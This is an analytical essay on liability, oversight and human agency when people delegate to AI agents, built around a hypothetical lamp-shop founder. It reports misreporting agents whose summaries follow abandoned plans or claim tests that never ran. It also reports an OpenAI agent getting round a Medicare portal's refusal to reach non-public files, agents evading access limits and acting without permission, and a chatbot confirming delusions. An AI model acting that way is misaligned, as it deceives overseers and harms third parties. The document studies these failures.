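Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee who goes off on business of his own. The user would then escape liability, and the developer would be liable for a defective product. The lantern case doesn't fit, because each price rise served the founder's goal of making a profit.

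Yao would require developers to make agents do four things:

- ask before any action that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people
- show how certain they are and where their information comes from
- check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal
- keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

Courts could hold missing records against whoever was supposed to keep them. California has already passed a law, AB 316, that bars people and companies who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously.

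Yao's proposal is in tension with that of Baum and colleagues, who want the founder to write down in detail how the agent should behave. Under the control test, the more she specifies about the agent's methods, the more she resembles an employer, and the more liability she may take on. A court might well distinguish between limiting an agent and directing its methods. If it didn't, a cautious lawyer could advise her to write as little as possible. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

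### Agents that hire other agents

The founder's agent may itself delegate. It might hire an advertising agent, which hires another agent to make pictures. If this third agent copies a photographer's work, the founder may not know that the agent exists.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for such chains. Each agent passes on only the permissions the next one needs. The advertising agent might get £300 of the founder's budget and the picture agent £20, with no access to her customers' details. Each agent also checks the work of the one it hired and signs a report on it. The founder's agent then checks the advertising agent's work and whether it properly checked the pictures.

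Liability passes back along the same chain. The founder's agent holds the advertising agent to their agreement, and the advertising agent seeks compensation from the picture agent. No agent can excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. At certain points, which Tomašev and colleagues call *liability firebreaks*, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. An agent can't pay damages itself, so accepting liability works only if a company will cover them or somebody has deposited money in advance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest such deposits for individual tasks.

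Tomašev and colleagues also worry about what management researchers call the *zone of indifference*, the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, each one may pass on a slightly distorted request because nothing in it breaks a rule. They therefore want agents to query requests that are permissible but ambiguous, and to involve a person when necessary.

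Another of the paper's rules may make it harder to pass on distant reasons. Under this rule, agents keep dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part. An agent can verify that a picture is the right size or that an advertisement brought in 400 visitors, but it has no comparable test for whether customers still trust the shop. A chain of verifiable parts could therefore satisfy every near reason but lose the distant one at the first handover, so somebody has to keep checking the whole against the founder's agenda. The paper sets out a framework and does not test any of this in practice.

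### Control on paper

Even if the founder has her agenda, monthly reviews and signed reports, critics can say that she has only *nominal control*, authority that exists on paper but makes no difference to what happens. Worse, everyone else may believe she is in charge because of the paperwork. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where a company puts a person into the process mainly to take the blame.

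Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda can become a ritual, and claim only that their requirements make this easier to notice. The idea of tracking suggests a simple test. The founder can change one consideration, for example by telling the agent that she no longer cares about repeat customers, and see in a simulation whether it behaves differently. If it doesn't, that line of her agenda wasn't influencing the agent. The test works only for reasons she thinks to try, and only if she makes time for it. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach demands a lot of the person in charge and will fail if she gets no support. Studies of people who supervise automated systems give some reason to expect this.

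They also doubt that present-day agents meet their three requirements in any serious sense. They keep the requirements anyway, and they think that when the stakes are high, people should wait before using a system that can't meet them.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A lamp shop is unlikely to be one, but an agent that chose among job applicants could be. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

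- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

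Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. Inspectability would help people monitor the system, articulability would help them interpret what it does, and modifiability, together with escalation triggers and outside limits, would help them override or stop it. The argument is stronger for understanding the system than for intervening in it. Someone who reads the record once a month can't reverse a rejection letter on the day it goes out, and calling her monthly reading "monitoring" is a stretch. An agenda and regular reviews would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14 by themselves, but they might if combined with triggers that reliably reach a competent person with the time and authority to stop the agent. Baum and colleagues likewise present the agenda as an addition to intervention during the work, and think compliance would depend on the case.

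They also identify a legal risk for organisations that take their advice. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. It is still unclear whether writing a detailed agenda would count as a substantial modification.

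## Whether supervisors can see and correct what agents do

The founder's agenda protects her customers only if somebody notices in time to act when the agent departs from it. Critics of AI agents doubt that people can do this reliably. Some conclude that people should delegate less to agents. Others blame the way companies design agents, which they think wears supervisors out.

### The case against handing over control

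In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people give an AI agent, the more risk they take on. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much the model decides, illustrated here with the shop.

| What the model decides | Example |
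|---|---|
| Nothing about what the program does next | It drafts a product description, and the founder pastes it in. |
| Which of several ready-made routes the program takes | It sorts emails into orders and complaints. |
| Which tool to run, and with what inputs | It looks up a missing parcel. |
| What to do next, and whether to continue | It runs the shop with the tools it has. |
| What new code to write and run | It writes its own software to connect the shop to a new marketplace. |

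They then consider how the things people hope to get from agents, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety, change from level to level. A more autonomous agent can help people more, but it can also replace them or encourage them to rely on it too much. Language models sometimes produce false statements that seem right, and these mistakes become more dangerous as agents gain autonomy. If the model only drafts product descriptions, the founder can delete a false one, but if it runs the shop, the same mistake may lead it to order the wrong bulbs, advertise them, and give wrong answers to the customers who complain.

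Some researchers conclude that nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

It is hard to say which systems this rules out. Coding agents already write and run code all day, usually under rules about what they may access or change. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on whether it follows the rules and whether anybody steps in when it doesn't. The paper argues from kinds of risk and doesn't measure how often agents do harm at each level of autonomy. If supervision worked well, the founder could give her agent a lot of autonomy with little risk.

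### Why supervision wears people out

Two of the same researchers, with a third, have since argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that current designs defeat the oversight they rely on. Someone using an agent is trying to get her own work done while also judging whether the agent's steps are safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and requests faster than she can read them. It keeps asking for permission, mostly for harmless things, so she starts to approve without reading. If it shows her a recommendation before she has formed a view, she is more likely to agree with it.

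Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983. The better an automatic system works, the less its operator has to do, and the less she knows about the situation when she suddenly has to step in. Supervisors may also lose their skills over the years, but inattention would be a problem even for an expert.

Training could make supervision worse. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired supervisor approves plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, so agents trained on her approvals may learn to write such plans, which then get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility that requires no one's intent, and they don't show it happening in a particular product.

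They propose six groups of remedies, which they think companies should combine.

| Remedy | What it involves | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Making people think before they approve | The founder writes down the price she would charge before she sees the agent's suggestion. |
| Decision design | Saving people's attention for decisions that need it | She reviews a week's price changes together, after software has checked the arithmetic. |
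| Behavioural monitoring | Measuring how well people are supervising | Software adds a fake £900 order to her list to see whether she spots it. |
| Training and exercises | Keeping up people's own skills and scepticism | She chooses a supplier without the agent's help now and then. |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and changes of task | She never reviews for more than half an hour at a time. |
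| Role design | Choosing supervisors who are competent and have reason to be careful | She pays a bookkeeper to check the refunds. |

A large company could do all of this. The founder has no one to share shifts with, and she profits from the sales she would be approving, a conflict of interest that role design is meant to prevent. Monitoring can also harm employees, because an employer could use data on how long they spend on each approval to decide whom to dismiss. And people who know that the software favours slow reviews can wait before they click.

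Mitchell and colleagues also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine only returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They agree that better explanations can help but doubt that these will solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and a wrong one can mislead. They answer those who expect agents to become so well behaved that nobody has to watch them by saying that nobody has demonstrated this yet. These replies are reasonable, but the paper draws its remedies largely from earlier research on automation and doesn't test whether they work together for people who supervise agents.

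To correct a harmful action, the founder has to see it, understand what is wrong with it, stop the agent from going further, and undo the damage. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

### Seeing the action

Even on a quiet day of 400 actions, checking everything at 30 seconds each would take the founder 3 hours and 20 minutes, while checking a random 5% would take about ten minutes. If 20 of the day's actions were harmful, the chance that her sample included at least one would be

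1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the same fault caused all 20, finding one would probably lead her to the rest, and if it continued all week, she would almost certainly find it. Random checks are therefore a good way to find a small fault that keeps recurring, but they would catch a single disastrous action only 5% of the time.

She could do better by checking the actions most likely to cause harm. If software picked out the 30 that spent money, contacted a customer or deleted something, she could check them all in 15 minutes. But this works only for the kinds of harm somebody anticipated, and probably nobody would have anticipated the lantern's 5% price rises.

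### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people read the agent's own report rather than the record of its actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with what the agents had done, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents on real projects. In nearly all of the sessions, software around the agent logged every action, such as reading a file, changing one or running a command. Most sessions also ended with a report, and in just under half the agent stated a plan that the researchers could recover.

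A language model picked out the claims in each report, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using simple rules where possible and a language model otherwise. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

A report has to be shorter than the log, but these reports also gave a poor general idea of the work. When a model saw only the report and listed the kinds of action it implied, its lists scored about 0.2 against the real log, where 1 would be a perfect match. The founder also couldn't treat a thin report as a warning sign, because reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

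Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether the reports were closer to the agents' plans or to their actions. Suppose the founder's agent plans to read a price list, change a price and test the checkout. It reads the list and changes the price, but never runs the test. It has carried out two of its three planned steps, so its divergence from the plan is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, close to the study's average of 0.36. It then reports that it changed the price and tested the checkout. Both claims fit the plan, but only one fits the log, so the report leans towards the plan by

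2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

A negative score means the report was closer to the log. The median score across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so the reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents diverged further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Agents that followed their plans tended to write reports that matched their actions, but those that abandoned their plans tended to write reports that still matched the plans. A founder who read the plan and the report could therefore find that they agreed even when the agent had done something else.

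The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but their method didn't pass their own check. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the 99 claims, while the researchers accepted only 36%. The two sets of verdicts agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. In one report they rejected, the agent said that all tests had passed, though the log showed that it hadn't run any. The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, so the sample doesn't show that most claims in ordinary reports are unsupported.

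The model's leniency doesn't undermine the figure of one in eleven, because matching claims to actions too generously would make the reports appear more complete than they were. The step that extracted the agents' plans passed its check. A more serious limit is that all sessions involved programming, and 83% came from Anthropic's Claude Code. Most reports also contained so few claims that the measure of how far they leaned towards the plan is coarse.

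### Failures that are hard to notice

In October 2026, Mittal, Neville and colleagues published *Babysitting AI Agents*, a broader study of what goes wrong when people delegate. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to pick out 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The most common were running on without making progress (15.4% of the reported failures), ignoring an instruction (13%), departing from the expected course of action (11.5%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%).

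Reddit posts can't show how common each failure is, since people tend to post about what annoys them and can't post about what they never noticed. So the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each user read short descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

People generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included getting round a security control and taking an important step without asking. Flattery, by contrast, is visible on the screen, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Five of 17 had known an agent to get round a security control, but it is impossible to tell how many of the others had missed it.

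These ratings record what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they would notice in practice. No more than 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. They may have learned to deal with it, or the cases that people notice may be the milder ones.

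When the researchers asked people how they would prevent such failures, the most common answer was to change the agent's instructions. After a misleading report, people more often proposed checking the work themselves, which takes the time they were trying to save.

### Understanding what is wrong

A supervisor can see an action and still not realise that it is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers supervise programming agents. The developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. They treated an agent's plan as a good guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on the plan is risky, given that the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps.

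Researchers who leave agents to work for hours face a similar problem. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 of them, and all had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that one mistaken condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result seemed suspicious to an expert.

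Suh and colleagues then built a tool, Atlas, that displays an agent's work as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run of agents' work in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The agents had worked for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers they had found, along with hypotheses and experiments. Both interfaces included the rejected directions, but the researchers found them much harder to pick out in the chat. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, and 13 said it took less work to use.

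These results show that people felt they understood the work better, but not that their understanding was correct. In an earlier study that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, an interface for finding agents' errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. The researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were sensible, so if a clearer display made the founder more confident without making her more accurate, she might hand over more work when she shouldn't.

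### Stopping the agent

Many agents ask permission before they act, so that the user can stop any step. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command.

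The researchers had made sure that nothing dangerous would run, whatever the testers chose. The testers caught the command only 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests.

If the founder were no better than the testers at recognising a harmful action, her daily random check would have far less than a 64% chance of catching one of the 20:

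1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.136)^20 ≈ 13%

This comparison is rough because the testers worked on a project set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The founder might well be more careful.

Anthropic used the results to justify asking people less often. Since August 2026, Claude Code on most individual and team plans has by default sent each action to a *classifier*, a separate AI check that blocks actions it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands in the test, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

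Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and some of its other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But people weren't randomly assigned to a method, so they may have used the two for different work. The classifier also missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

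People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some may have rejected plans because they changed their minds about what they wanted, but users can hardly have been approving plans out of habit. This somewhat supports the idea that the founder should put her effort into setting the agenda.

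Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong, though the figures don't show whether they intervene at the right moments. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the agent needed less correction, but staff may also have been watching less closely.

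### Undoing the damage

Programmers can often reverse an agent's work because their tools keep earlier versions of every file. One user in Mittal and colleagues' study discarded all of an agent's changes, redid the job by hand, and still rated the failure as only slightly serious. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. At that rate, the founder would have about one such action a day to check.

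But a shop's irreversible actions are harder to pick out. The agent uses the same tool to send an email thanking a customer as it does to send one revealing another customer's address, and the founder can't take back either email.

A case in Australia shows how long a problem can go uncorrected. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had refused the agent some information and the agent found a way round this. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

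The government's systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it in a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. The agency responsible took another five days to report it to the national cyber security centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. By then the breach was over, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

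The people who could supervise this agent worked for OpenAI, but the files belonged to someone else. The founder's customers and suppliers are in much the same position as the Australian government. They can't read her agent's record or switch the agent off, so they depend on her to notice a problem and tell them.

OpenAI has also acted before harm reached its customers. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Stopping the release took a testing programme and a willingness to delay a product. The founder can switch off her agent whenever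 she likes, but she has no testing staff, so she may first hear of a problem from a customer.

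## What directing agents does to people, and who gets to direct

Suppose the founder's supervision works. Her agent follows the agenda and reports accurately, and the shop makes the profit she wanted. She could still end the year less able to decide what to do next, and people who don't direct agents could have less say over their lives.

### Getting what one wants

Someone whose parents pick a good career for her may enjoy it for forty years. She gets what she wants, but she hasn't exercised much agency, because agency involves forming goals, pursuing them and revising them for her own reasons. An AI agent can be very good at giving a person what she wants without helping her do any of these things.

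People also want different things at different times. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a white paper in which Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT, imagines a finance chief preparing for an earnings call. At her best she wants to question every assumption, but at midnight she wants to get rid of seventeen open decisions and go home. If she then tells her agent to "clear the queue", it acts on what she wants while tired, because that is when she gave the instruction.

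Schrage suggests holding each proposed decision, with the reasoning behind it, until someone has reviewed it. This might save the founder from a rash order to borrow money. But she would have to exempt orders to stop the agent, or the delay would make it harder to switch off. The proposal is theoretical, and the Initiative reports no test of it.

### How a helpful AI could reduce a person's options

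*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI system can reduce people's agency even if it understands their intentions perfectly and tries to serve them. A system that aims at people's approval can win it by finding better solutions to their problems, or by changing people so that they want things that are easier to supply. The second may be less work. People might not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. The argument is mainly about future systems far more capable than people.

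Mitelut and colleagues define agency by looking ahead. A person has agency to the extent that she will have worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve them. Each goal gets a score, *f*, for how much it would add to her well-being and how achievable it is, and the sum of the scores measures her agency. In an *agency-preserving interaction*, the AI estimates the scores that would follow from each possible action:

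agency after the action = *U*₁ × *f*₁ + *U*₂ × *f*₂ + …

*U* is 1 for any goal that the action improves or leaves as good as before. For a goal that it makes worse, *U* is a penalty the designers choose. The AI then picks the action with the highest total of expected approval and remaining agency. A fuller version also counts the agency of everyone else the action affects.

Suppose the founder's options are running the shop (5), keeping her day job (4) and going back to college (3), for a total of 12. The agent proposes putting her savings into stock, which would raise the shop to 9 but cut college to 1. A simple sum would rise to 14, so the plan would look good for her agency. If a goal that gets worse is instead scored as *U* = −3, the total is 9 + 4 − 3 = 10, and the plan counts as a loss.

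However, a plan that put college completely out of reach would pass under this formula. College would score 0, and −3 × 0 is 0, so the total would be 13, even though the plan is worse for her than the one that failed. Designers could fix this by penalising the size of the drop in a score. Reliable scores are harder to get, and Mitelut and colleagues accept that calculating them for everyone may be impossible. They suggest starting with a check against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would rule out some terrible actions but is too coarse for a decision like the founder's.

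They also simulated a person choosing among four options 10,000 times. All four were equally rewarding in the long run. In one version, random outside influences changed how much she valued each option, and she still chose all four about equally often. In the next version, an AI recommended whichever option it calculated was most valuable, and the recommendation slightly raised that option's value to her. This nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence, but she ended up choosing a single option.

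Such a small nudge matters because it keeps pushing in the same direction. If random pushes have a typical size of 1, then 10,000 of them mostly cancel out and leave a net change of around √10,000, or 100. Over the same period, 10,000 nudges of 0.005 add up to 50, all in favour of the option already ahead.

The simulated person collected more reward with the AI than without it because the favoured option had become more valuable to her, but she wanted fewer things. She lost options more slowly when the AI relied only on her original values. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift those values preserved her choices better, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

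The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, and its simulated person never gets bored or asks a friend for advice. It shows that a weak, steady influence could narrow someone's choices, but not that real AI systems have this influence.

A more basic objection is that learning and delegation always close some options. Someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon probably won't become a concert pianist, and someone who hires an accountant may never learn tax law. Mitelut and colleagues consider the similar objection that giving up freedoms for a safer and more predictable life is a natural part of evolution. They ask who would be entitled to accept that trade for everybody, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all agency to a technology with no clear upper limit.

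That reply is about humanity as a whole and doesn't help much with the founder. For her, it matters more whether she chose to narrow her options and whether she could widen them again. The surgeon knew roughly what she was giving up, but the simulated person stopped choosing three options without having a reason to reject them.

### Whether people lose their skills

People can lose options when they lose the skills those options require. Some of the best evidence comes from doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures that they performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. They may have come to rely on the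 AI, but other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for more research, not as proof.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The table gives the percentage of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

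| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

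Both studies cover months or a few years, and neither measures planning. They also don't show how much a loss of skill would matter while the AI keeps working. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A patient might therefore be better off with a doctor who uses AI, even if that doctor has become worse at finding adenomas without it.

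In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, work out what they value, or act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, in their example, isn't disempowered if she has GPS. Similarly, the founder can probably forget how to do her bookkeeping without much harm. But if she forgets how to tell an honest supplier from a dishonest one, she will also find it harder to tell when her agent has chosen badly.

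Ethan Mollick makes a related argument on his site, One Useful Thing. If agents make all the interesting decisions and leave people to approve work and handle failures, people lose the best part of their work and stop developing the judgement they will need later. He wants agents to involve people in interesting decisions, as well as when the agents need permission, expertise or fresh ideas. One reader objected that managers have no motive to keep the enjoyable parts of a job if doing so makes automation less efficient. The founder can keep choosing the lamps herself because she is her own manager, but an employee may not get that choice.

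### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for people surrendering their judgement. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about society as a whole. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since they could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

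Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

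Some people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send them. Some of them exchanged 50 to 100 or more messages with it this way. A few later regretted sending what Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, but the true rate may be higher because people who regret a message don't always return to tell the chatbot.

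Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is some evidence for the mechanism that Mitelut and colleagues propose, since a company that trained its models on such approval could make the problem worse. The ratings may also mean that people sometimes want to defer to somebody else, as patients often do with doctors. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

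Claude models sorted the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which isn't very demanding on a four-level scale. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months. It also covered a chatbot, whose users still had to send the messages themselves. The founder's agent sends them for her, so she has one fewer chance to notice that they don't sound like her.

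### What people want to keep

People don't want to delegate everything to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each participant considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 and rated how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and creative work 1.93, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Participants wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%.

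People who worried that automating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, even after adjusting for other differences. The effect was small. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a 0.08-point drop in desired automation, while each extra point of trust in the agent went with a 0.47-point rise. So if agents become more trustworthy, people may well hand over some activities they enjoy.

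Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One person wanted the agent to help find an appointment but ask before confirming it. Yet only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control. The other respondents may have assumed they would stay in charge, or may not have cared. The survey described hypothetical agents, and most respondents already viewed AI positively, so it is a weak guide to what the public will do once such agents are cheap and familiar.

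The founder decides what to keep when she sets up her agent. Her customers have to deal with it whatever they would have preferred.

### Who can set and override what

If human agency now consists largely of directing AI agents, people need access to an agent, the money to run it, and the authority to give it orders. Someone with all three may still control only part of the agent, as the founder does.

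| Party | What it can set | What it can override |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trains the model | How the model tends to behave and what it refuses to do | Everybody else's instructions, by retraining or withdrawing the model |
| The company that supplies the agent | Standing rules, available tools and default limits | The founder's instructions, by restricting or closing her account |
| The founder | The final goal, the agenda and the budget | The agent's decisions, and she can switch it off |
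| A customer | Her own requests | Nothing inside the shop, though she can complain, sue or buy elsewhere |

Suppose the company that supplies the agent earns a commission from one payment service, and its standing rules require the agent to use that service. The founder finds a cheaper one and tells the agent to switch, but the agent refuses. She can move the shop to another company's agent, but she may lose a year of notes on suppliers and customers if the first company won't let her export them. Until she moves, she has to answer to her customers for a payment service she didn't choose.

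The same person has different amounts of control in different parts of her life. The founder directs one agent, but her bank, landlord and insurer may all use agents that make decisions about her. Someone with no agent of her own is only subject to agents that others direct. She still has some power over the shop as long as it needs her money, and over her employer as long as it needs her work. Some researchers worry that this power could disappear.

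### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also have to take account of people because they can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

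About 60% of American output goes to labour. People spend their wages, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI took over two thirds of paid work and the corresponding pay, labour's share would fall to 20%, and 40% of output would go to the AI's owners unless governments redistributed it. Each shopkeeper who replaced her staff with an agent would have made a sensible decision, but the replaced workers would have less to spend in shops.

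Governments would also depend less on their citizens if they were funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. They now need a productive population to tax, so they have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can often ignore most people as long as they keep the army and the elite loyal.

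Changes in one area could make it harder to resist changes in another. People might vote to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A company that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't, so even managers who dislike the trend toward less oversight would have to follow it.

People might not feel poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people live comfortably on investments or public payments while the economy increasingly serves other purposes. Disempowerment is *absolute* when people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment resembles the simulation, since people get much of what they want but have little influence over what happens next.

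The comparison with oil states suggests a limit to the argument, because strong institutions can survive a windfall. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, although it still depends on its people's work and taxes. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work but politicians still court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from a system that workers keep in place. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was necessary.

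### Fewer people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to do something on a large scale has usually needed many people to cooperate. If the founder had ten employees and decided to sell lamps that she knew were dangerous, one of them might refuse to pack them or warn the customers. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

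With agents, she might not need any employees. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about the police and the army. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and has to avoid antagonising them because they can refuse or join a coup. A government with automated security forces would face less risk of either and be better able to predict and suppress protest, so a few people could do things that used to require the consent of thousands.

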